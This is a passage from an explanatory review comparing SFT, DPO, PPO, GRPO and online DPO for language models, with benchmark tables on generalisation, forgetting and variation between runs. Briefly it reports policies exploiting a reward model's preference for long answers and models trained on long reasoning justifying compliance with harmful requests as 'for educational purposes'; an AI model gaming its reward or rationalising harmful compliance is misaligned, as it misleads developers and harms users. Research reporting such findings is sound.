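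At 7 billion parameters, SFT scored 80.3% with flexible scoring, DPO 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%. The change of scoring method cut DPO's lead over SFT from 7.4 points to 4.7 and moved SimPO from first place to fourth, behind DPO, IPO and KTO.

The differences between methods nearly disappeared on MATH and general reasoning benchmarks. Li compared five methods, including a version of GRPO, across tasks at 1.5 billion parameters. Their scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, where SFT scored 27.0% and DPO 26.5%. Averaged over three general reasoning benchmarks, the scores of six methods spanned 0.47 points, and none differed from the starting model's score by more than 0.3 points.

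This is the study's most direct evidence on generalisation, and it favours neither SFT nor DPO. Learning to solve school problems didn't make the model better or noticeably worse at general reasoning. But the training was light (SFT at this size took 14 minutes on one processor), and longer training might have caused more transfer or more forgetting. The general benchmarks are also multiple choice, so they can miss changes in the model's writing. Li's main comparison didn't include PPO, so these results don't show how DPO compares with it.

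### Variants of DPO and variation between runs

Li also compared DPO with 19 alternative losses, training five versions of each at 1.5 billion parameters. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, followed by DPOP at 53.6%, and SimPO came last at 38.2%. Only SimPO's difference from DPO was statistically significant.

Li used a strict threshold for significance because, across 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Dividing 5% by 19 gave a threshold of 0.26%. ORPO's result had a p-value of 1.3%, so it would have been significant as a single comparison but did not meet the stricter threshold.

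Failing this test isn't evidence that the variants are equal to DPO. Li estimates that the experiment could detect differences of one point, but that is hard to believe because a 4-point lead did not pass the test. The two leading methods, ORPO and DPOP, both have a term that helps keep the preferred answer probable. This may well help in mathematics, although DPOP removed much of DPO's benefit in Chen and colleagues' chat tests.

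SimPO's poor result may reflect its settings. Li gave it a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same as DPO, and a $\gamma$ of 0.5. SimPO averages over tokens, so with these settings the preferred answer's tokens would have to be, on average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's to reach the target margin. Li used default settings for each variant to reflect ordinary practice, and acknowledges that tuning might recover some of the difference.

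Repeated runs are useful only if they differ, so researchers usually change the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples, among other things. Li discovered that the software had ignored the seed when ordering the data, so supposedly separate runs of SFT and DPO were identical. After Li fixed this, three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, all below the original 51.2%. Two runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

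Li repeated the experiments at those two sizes but not at 7 billion parameters. The paper lists zero variation for SFT and DPO at the largest size, but the fault caused this. DPO's lead there effectively comes from one run of each method. A 7-point lead is probably too big to be due to chance in the data order, but the 2-point difference between DPO and SimPO could be. An appendix reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions in the variant study had identical final training losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in their scores.

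Li is the study's only author, and no other team has yet reported repeating the experiments. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Google Research project, was much larger. According to Li, it compared 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs but used only one model size, so it could not have shown a reversal like the one between SFT and DPO.

Variation between runs also makes PPO's narrow win in the Tülu 2 experiments less certain. Ivison and colleagues list one score per model, and two DPO runs with different seeds can differ by more than 0.7 points. Averaging over five datasets and many benchmarks reduces this noise, and PPO was ahead on all five datasets, so its lead is probably real. But a second run could easily change the order on any single dataset, such as HH-RLHF, where PPO led by 0.1 points.

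Some newer comparisons of DPO and PPO handle this better. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) averages three training runs for each method, picks settings and checkpoints on held-out prompts, and uses AlpacaEval only for the final test. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares GRPO, PPO and DPO, searches widely over settings for all three, and includes a check over five seeds. But its main results show the best run from each search, which can overstate how well a method performs if its results vary a lot.

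## Whether the loss or fresh samples make the difference

PPO and DPO differ in their loss and their data. DPO contrasts pairs of answers, usually collected beforehand, while PPO rewards single answers that the model has just written. Either difference could explain why one method beats the other, so several teams have tried changing one at a time.

### Where each method fits

| | Offline data | On-policy data |
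|---|---|---|
| **Contrastive loss** | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO | Online DPO, online IPO |
| **Reward-based reinforcement learning** | Rarely used | PPO, GRPO |

SFT fits in neither row because it only raises the probability of its examples. It can use either kind of data, though. The bottom left cell is nearly empty because PPO is designed to learn from the model's own current answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop. The current model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, the DPO loss updates the model, and the updated model writes the next answers. Iterative DPO does the same in large rounds instead of at every step. Both usually need a reward model or a judge, but neither needs a value network.

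*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that when every answer is either right or wrong, GRPO's objective amounts to a contrast between the right and wrong answers in a group, which makes it similar to DPO's. The two losses still differ, as *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) demonstrates with a small example. If a group contains only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, GRPO's normalised scores for them differ by 2. Adding two worse answers to the group shrinks that difference to about 0.9, whereas in DPO other answers have no effect on a pair's margin.

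With perfect optimisation, the choice of row might not matter. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that online DPO and a method that refits a reward model after each round produce identical policies from the same comparisons. Real optimisation is far from perfect, so answering the question takes experiments.

### Fresh answers from a new labeller

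Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with both versions of DPO. The offline version learned from existing human-labelled pairs. In the online version, the model wrote two answers at each step and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them. Human raters then compared the results:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
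|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On summarisation, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Online versions of IPO and SLiC also beat their offline versions.

Online and offline DPO differed in their labeller as well as their answers. When Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the labeller, online DPO's win rate against offline DPO fell from 82% to 36%, with Gemini Pro as the judge. With PaLM 2-S, which is between the two in size, the win rate was 47%. A large part of online DPO's lead therefore came from the quality of PaLM 2-L's labels, and fresh answers with poor labels were no better than old answers with human labels.

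In a further run, Guo and colleagues trained online DPO on fresh answers with the same reward model they had used for reinforcement learning, and online DPO did better than reinforcement learning. So the DPO loss was not a disadvantage when both methods had on-policy data and the same source of rewards.

### Fresh answers with the same labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the labelling problem by giving both versions the same starting information. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model stood in for human labellers and relabelled four public datasets. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on those pairs with the IPO loss. The online version used the same loss on the model's own fresh answers, ranked by a second preference model. That second model was trained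 only on the relabelled pairs, so it had no extra information about the golden model's preferences.

They compared the online and offline versions at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, with the golden model as judge. Both versions improved and then declined. The online version generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, most clearly on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, even though they searched over settings only for the offline version. The test prompts came from the training data, though, so the experiment measured answer quality on familiar prompts, not generalisation.

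The team then tested five possible explanations. One was that the online model simply saw a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved every pair from the online run and trained a new model on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Shuffling them a little did no harm, but in fully random order they worked hardly better than the ordinary offline data on three of the four datasets. The pairs seem to have helped because each one arrived while the model was still writing similar answers.

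Coverage isn't completely ruled out. When SFT on the better answer of each pair replaced IPO, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger models, the shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks tested.

Low-quality offline data was another possible explanation. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the finished online model write both answers in each pair. These answers were much better than the originals, but training on them barely improved the SFT model. Pairs in which the SFT model had written one of the answers worked better, presumably because they contained information about the model's behaviour at the start of training.

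The third idea was that offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad. They were less accurate at this than the separate preference models, but the more accurate offline models did not tend to write better answers. The online models ranked slightly under half of the dataset's pairs correctly and still wrote the best answers.

The remaining explanations, the contrastive loss and model size, did not account for the gap. It persisted with the SFT-style loss on most datasets, and it narrowed only slowly as the model grew to 11 billion parameters.

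### How preference pairs go out of date

The shuffling experiment fits a simple account of why fresh answers help. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to the question about the sky: that air scatters blue light, that the sky reflects the sea, or that the air contains a blue gas. The recorded pair marks the scattering answer as better than the sea answer. Training on this pair nearly eliminates the sea answer, but some of the lost probability goes to the gas answer.

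| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering (correct) | 30% | 70% |
| Reflection of the sea | 60% | 2% |
| Blue gas | 10% | 28% |
| Chance that two fresh answers are scattering and sea | 36% | 3% |
| Chance that two fresh answers are scattering and gas | 6% | 39% |

The recorded pair addresses the model's main mistake at the start, but by the end the model hardly ever makes that mistake. Offline DPO can keep widening the pair's margin without correcting the answer about gas. If the model instead writes two new answers, there is a 39% chance that one will be about scattering and the other about gas. A competent labeller will pick the one about scattering, and the update then targets the current mistake.

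Fresh samples can help without new human labels. The reward model may have been trained on the same labels as DPO, but it scores answers that the model being tuned is likely to give now. So if the reward model can't detect the problem with the gas answer, fresh samples would be useless or harmful.

### When fresh answers matter most

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separated the effect of fresh answers from that of pushing down bad ones, which DPO and PPO do but SFT does not. They expected both fresh answers and pushing down bad ones to matter most when the reference model rarely gives the best answers.

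The first experiment used a toy problem in which an answer was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. With the total amount of data fixed, frequently sampling small batches worked better than occasionally sampling large ones, because each update used answers from a more recent version of the model. The difference was much larger when the best answers were rare at the start.

Next, they trained language models with artificial rewards for length, which made it possible to measure true performance exactly:

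| Rewarded answers | Fresher samples with PPO | DPO instead of SFT on preferred answers | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible (rare at the start) | Better | Better | Best of all methods |
| Close to the average length (common at the start) | Little difference | Little difference | About the same as the others |

Online DPO did better than both PPO and offline DPO on the first task. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that fresh samples identify the available answers and that the contrastive loss then quickly moves probability between them. They don't claim that online DPO always beats PPO.

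The two effects also appeared separately on realistic data. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm instructions, fresher samples gave higher rewards for both a simple reinforcement learning method and a reward-weighted form of SFT. Offline DPO beat SFT trained on the preferred answers, both in this setting and with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. This result matters for the comparison with SFT because both methods had the same offline pairs and only DPO used the rejected answers. However, Tajwar and colleagues combined fresh samples with the contrastive loss only in the toy and length problems.

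### Online DPO against GRPO

The clearest later comparison is by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on real users' requests to ChatGPT, where a reward model scored the answers. Even in offline DPO, the model learned from its own answers, but it wrote them all before training began. The DPO versions were meant to differ only in how often the model writing the answers was updated.

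These are the scores, with GPT-4o judging the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

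Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO on every test, including by 23 points on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO were about level, each ahead on one of the chat benchmarks. In mathematics, results were as good when the model generating the training answers was updated every 100 steps as when it was updated every step. This agrees with Tang's finding that answers from a slightly older version of the model do no harm. On chat, updating only every 100 steps was too unstable.

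They also tried two ways of making DPO more like GRPO. One averaged the DPO loss over every pairing of a right and a wrong answer, and the other added the GRPO loss. Neither made a substantial difference, which is fairly good evidence that, for this model, the choice of loss mattered much less than how recently the answers were sampled.

This comparison doesn't show that DPO and GRPO are equally efficient, because DPO trains on one pair from each group of answers and GRPO trains on all of them. It also didn't include a PPO run. Comparing online DPO, GRPO and PPO with the same number of sampled answers would be more informative, but none of these studies does so.

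*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on protein structure prediction, giving each the same number of scored predictions per protein. With 100 scores, there was almost no difference. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.708 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The result may not carry over to language models, but it matches what the account of ageing pairs predicts, since a model has more time to move away from its old answers in a longer run.

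Li found a gap in the same direction in the 2026 study of Qwen models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, against 49.1% for offline DPO. The two methods differed in both the loss and the freshness of the answers, so the 9-point gap can't be attributed to either alone. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead. Two other versions of GRPO also used fresh answers but scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at the larger size, so fresh answers evidently can't make up for a loss that doesn't work.

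*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained models in two rounds, with every combination of fresh (on-policy) and older (off-policy) pairs. It concluded that older pairs help more early on and fresh pairs help more later. This may be because a weak model has few good answers of its own to learn from.

### Keeping earlier abilities

On-policy data may also reduce forgetting, whatever the loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the same combinations of factors as Tajwar and colleagues, using tasks with right and wrong answers. Models trained on-policy kept more of their earlier abilities, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), SFT on answers from the initial model caused severe forgetting, but SFT on regularly refreshed answers caused little or none. Neither experiment used human preferences, so they are indirect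 evidence about DPO, but they suggest that some of the forgetting after offline training comes from the data.

### The price of fresh answers

Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, to change a model's behaviour visibly. People can't label that many samples during training, so a reward model or another language model has to label them, and its mistakes become part of the training signal.

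A reward model's mistakes get worse as training proceeds. In Tang's experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the online model's answers moved away from those the preference model had learned from, which may partly explain the online model's eventual decline. In Lanchantin's chat experiments, the reward model favoured long answers, so the answers grew longer. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints using a reward adjusted for length. Offline DPO can also learn a bias from its labels, but it doesn't keep generating new answers that exploit a reward model's errors.

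Generating answers also takes computing power. Lanchantin and colleagues set aside 8 processors for this in most runs, alongside 32 for training. Answers are easier to generate in parallel when the model that generates them is updated less often, and Tajwar's team found that PPO could make eight updates on the same sample without losing performance. Most of the benefit of fresh samples may therefore be available with less computing power than it takes to generate new answers for every update.

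### How much of DPO's deficit comes from offline data

Lanchantin's results roughly separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the loss. Keeping the DPO loss but training on fresh answers added 5 points on Math500, 23 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO then changed those scores by −0.6, −3.7 and +3.9 points. In this experiment, offline DPO trailed reinforcement learning almost entirely because of its data. The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model and GRPO rather than PPO, but Guo's run with a shared reward model and Tajwar's length experiments support the same conclusion. The main exception is programming, where Xu and colleagues found that iterative DPO did much worse than PPO, though it refreshed its answers only between rounds.

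Offline data is a good explanation for why DPO often writes worse answers than PPO, but there is much less evidence that it makes DPO lose more when the domain changes. Online DPO's gains carried over to somewhat unfamiliar inputs, since the chat benchmarks used prompts from different sources than the training requests. They didn't carry over to a different kind of task, as online DPO on chat lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. None of these studies tested online DPO on the move from Reddit posts to news. In Karouzos's version of that test, offline DPO after SFT already matched PPO and GRPO on news with Llama.

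## Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

People arguing for preference tuning often quote the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which is the title of a study of a card game and a navigation task (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The study used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared PPO with SFT using a reward model trained on human preferences. Neither the main experiments in Chu and Zhai's study nor those in the later studies that supported or disputed the slogan included DPO. These studies bear on DPO only indirectly, mostly by showing why SFT sometimes fails on new tasks.

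### New rules for an old game

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. With a jack, a 10, a 4 and an ace, a correct answer in training is 10 + 10 + 4 × 1. In the test the jack is worth 11, so the same calculation gives 25, and a correct answer is 11 + 10 + 4 − 1.

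In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", but must use relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test.

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of computing power. These are the scores under the new rules, as the share of card games solved or of navigation steps taken correctly:

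| Task | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse every time. But PPO added only about 3 points in the card game, and the model still failed about 85% of the games. These results are much stronger evidence that long SFT on a single rule does harm than that reinforcement learning teaches transferable arithmetic. PPO helped more when only the pictures changed. Training on black cards with PPO raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

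Some of PPO's gain depended on feedback from a checker, which responded to each attempt before the model tried again. PPO improved the score under the new card rule by 6 points when the model had up to ten attempts, but by half a point when it had one.

PPO also needed SFT. When the researchers applied it directly to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model's replies were too rambling for the checker to score. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, PPO could not restore performance under the new rule.

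### Why SFT ignored the new rule

A model could fail the test because it can't play under the new rule or because it doesn't notice that the rule has changed. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one Sokoban test, the prompt told the model to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four directions, but the program accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

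After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these trick puzzles. It solved none when the program followed the prompt. The model could evidently still play but was ignoring the instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so ignoring them had never raised the loss.

Lin and colleagues then tried two changes to the data. They varied the instructions from one example to the next, and they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO for comparison:

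| Training | Familiar Sokoban | Renamed moves (average of three tests) | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, with face cards as 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91% | 88% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90% | 67% | 10% | 80% |

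In the last column, varied instructions raised the score by only one point on the card rule that Chu's team had tested, and nearly all the improvement came from worked reasoning. This doesn't support Lin and colleagues' claim that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu's team reported. Varied instructions did help when the new rule used only small numbers. With face cards worth 5, the score rose from 23% to 71%.

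SFT with both changes beat GRPO in nearly every test, but the comparison slightly favours SFT. The worked reasoning it trained on came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. GRPO also trained badly in some cases, and its Llama version solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including those with new rules, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

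They also added a penalty to SFT for straying from the starting model. This matters for DPO because the *THaLLE* report suggested that DPO's reference model slows its overfitting. The penalty did not reliably help. At its strongest, it raised Llama's scores on the three sets of renamed moves from zero to 9%, 44% and 77%, but lowered its score on familiar puzzles from 92% to 78%. Qwen's scores on renamed moves stayed at 1% or below. In the card game, the same penalty cut Llama's score under the familiar rule from 71% to 10%.

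### From mathematics to other subjects

Card games are a long way from ordinary use. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics carries over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no earlier post-training, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. GRPO received a reward for each right answer. Every figure here is an average over four benchmarks:

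| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The paper gives GRPO's average for other reasoning as 60.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.

SFT did generalise to other kinds of reasoning. The average score across science, medicine, planning and code rose by 15 points, although the coding score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. But SFT hurt performance on non-reasoning tasks, such as following formatting instructions and answering questions about a passage.

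The score fell most on HaluEval, from 35.7% to 2.3%. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual content from made-up content. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the SFT model was probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. In one example, its response to a request for a resignation email was full of words like "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model seems to have learned to treat every request as a mathematics problem, which fails the user but is different from losing knowledge.

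Huan and colleagues also tested released models from other developers. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models did worse on non-reasoning tasks than the models they started from, while four of the five reinforcement learning models did better. The controlled experiment is better evidence, because the two groups of released models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which can lose more on a test of following instructions, while all five reinforcement learning models started from base models.

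### Longer training and better solutions

SFT in that experiment lasted only one and a half epochs. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that this was too short. They trained the same base model on 20,480 problems, again with solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, they saw much the same pattern as Huan's team, with large gains in mathematics and worse instruction following. When they continued to eight epochs, most scores outside mathematics recovered and rose above where they had been before training.

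Here GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions:

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 solutions, one epoch | 92.9% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 solutions, eight epochs | 94.9% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 solutions, eight epochs | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
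| 20,000 solutions without the thinking, eight epochs | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath, a lower-quality set of solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

The second and third rows used the same number of updates and the same batch size. Training on 2,500 solutions eight times worked better than training on 20,000 once, the opposite of what we would expect if the model tended to memorise. Ren and colleagues think long solutions are hard to learn from. Early in training, the model copied their length and followed unproductive lines of reasoning. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate.

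They saw clear overfitting across most benchmarks only when they trained for 16 epochs at double the usual learning rate and did not lower the rate towards the end. The Zephyr team, by contrast, had found that more than one epoch of SFT on ordinary dialogues was enough to make long DPO training harmful. The number of epochs is evidently a poor measure of overfitting when the data are so different.

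The results also depended on the training data and model size. Training on the NuminaMath solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. Training on worked reasoning from a toy arithmetic game raised the GPQA score to 53.0%, more than training on real mathematics solutions with the thinking removed did. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy only the length of the solutions.

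Ren and colleagues showed that SFT can generalise, but they trained no model with reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether it generalises as well as GRPO. Their best SFT model outscored Huan's GRPO model on GPQA (63.3% against 57.7%) and LiveCodeBench (55.1% against 40.6%), and scored about the same on IFEval. But this comparison is rough, because the two teams' scores for the untrained model differ by up to 19 points.

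### Matching the number of answers

Reinforcement learning also usually trains on far more answers than SFT. GRPO might sample eight answers to a problem, while SFT uses one. To test how much this matters, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on 12 general reasoning benchmarks.

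The solutions for SFT came from two models. One was the larger Qwen3-14B, and the other was Qwen2.5-7B itself after the GRPO run:

| Training | Answers used for SFT | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8 |
| GRPO | | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,600 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's answers | 14,500 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a 70/30 mixture | About 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 138,000 | 36.7 |
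| SFT on the GRPO model's answers | 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a 90/10 mixture | 138,000 | 44.4 |

Most of each mixture came from the GRPO model. SFT scored well below GRPO when trained on one answer per problem, but matched it when trained on about 138,000 answers, as many as GRPO had sampled. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO, which Hou and colleagues describe as better generalisation. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, before counting any variation between training runs, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5.

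They used the GRPO model's answers because that model is derived from Qwen2.5-7B, the model they were training. Its solutions should therefore be closer to what Qwen2.5-7B would write, and easier to learn from than those of a stronger but unrelated model. This is a sensible way to test whether the SFT loss is the obstacle, and the result suggests it isn't.

This result is much weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because SFT was copying answers from a model already trained with GRPO. A developer without such a model would have only the Qwen3-14B answers, and SFT on 138,000 of those was still 7 points behind. Lin's worked reasoning also came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the same reservation applies.

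The extra answers seem to have helped partly because they were varied. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as factoring or arguing by symmetry. One answer per problem from the GRPO model covered 101 methods, and eight answers per problem covered 132. When they trained only on solutions that used common methods, the model used rare ones less often in the tests. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of answers worked less well than training once on all of them, with the same amount of computing. This conflicts with Ren's result, though every example in Ren's smaller set was still a different problem.

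About 98,600 of the 138,000 answers were wrong. Although SFT made these wrong answers more likely, training on the full set gave better scores than training on only the 39,600 correct answers. Two language models rated the reasoning in most of the wrong answers as mostly correct. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones made no real difference (43.4 against 43.7).

Some of GRPO's gain on the general reasoning average may come from finishing more often with an answer in the expected form, rather than from better reasoning. Four of the 12 benchmarks account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. One is MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on it before training, 45.7% after GRPO and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem. As with HaluEval, a score as far below guessing as 1.1% suggests that the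 scorer could not read many of the answers.

Reinforcement learning may also generalise better because the model learns mostly from problems of moderate difficulty. If every answer in a GRPO group is right, or every one is wrong, each answer's reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Hou and colleagues found that removing the problems GRPO had never solved from the SFT data improved SFT's general reasoning, even though it left fewer examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies vision-language models, also proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap.

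### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model can do well on new kinds of problems and still lose abilities it had before. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this loss by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks for common sense, general knowledge and programming. They tried dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

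The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities. Each improvement in the SFT models came with a loss in other abilities, and this trade-off was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment. Developers can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

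In the toy experiment, a small network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was odd if the image was odd, or even if it was even. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network sees an even digit and initially answers "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% and "7" 50%. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the network already gives, so the network might end up answering "4" 80% of the time and "2" 20%. An SFT dataset might label every such image "2", which would teach the network to give only that answer. Both trained networks would always be right, but their KL divergences from the original network, calculated as in the RLHF penalty, would be 0.69 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for SFT.

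Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing SFT labels that kept the divergence as small as possible. A model trained on those labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A model trained with SFT on answers from a reinforcement-learned model forgot roughly as much as the model that wrote the answers. Both results fit Hou's, because the data mattered more than the loss.

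Huan's models show the same pattern. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after GRPO and 0.283 after one version of SFT. Ren's results are harder to explain by distance alone, because the models recovered lost abilities as training continued. If forgetting depends only on distance from the base model, that shouldn't happen unless the models also moved back towards it. But Ren's base models had little skill at following instructions, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

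Safety did not recover in the same way. In Ren's experiments, SFT on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their reasoning would justify complying, for instance on the grounds that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much less when the researchers trained models on the same solutions with the reasoning removed.

Whether DPO shares the benefit of reinforcement learning, which forgets less, depends on the cause. A comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues pointed to on-policy data rather than learning from wrong answers, a rival explanation they cite from Lai and colleagues. If the rival explanation were right, DPO should share the benefit, because it also learns from wrong answers. The comparison included an offline method that pushes down wrong answers as DPO does, which makes it the closest any of these experiments comes to testing DPO.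 The result suggests that ordinary DPO on old answers would not get the full benefit.

In the earlier Pythia experiments on Reddit summaries, the DPO model moved further from the SFT model than the PPO model did. If the distance rule also holds for preference training, the DPO model should have forgotten more, but those experiments measured only the quality of summaries, not the models' other abilities.

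## What released models report stage by stage

Developers who release a model usually combine SFT with DPO, reinforcement learning or both. Some publish benchmark scores after each stage, so readers can see how much DPO added to a well-prepared SFT model.

### Tülu 3 and its unseen benchmarks

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. SFT used about 940,000 prompts. For DPO, GPT-4o rated answers from several models, including the Tülu SFT model. These ratings produced about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model and 334,000 for the 70B one. RLVR used PPO on about 30,000 mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check.

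The team used length-normalised DPO, which divides the implicit reward by the number of tokens in the answer. They set beta to 5, which for a 50-token answer is equivalent to a beta of 0.1 in ordinary DPO, so the setting is less strict than it sounds.

| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 70B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
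| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
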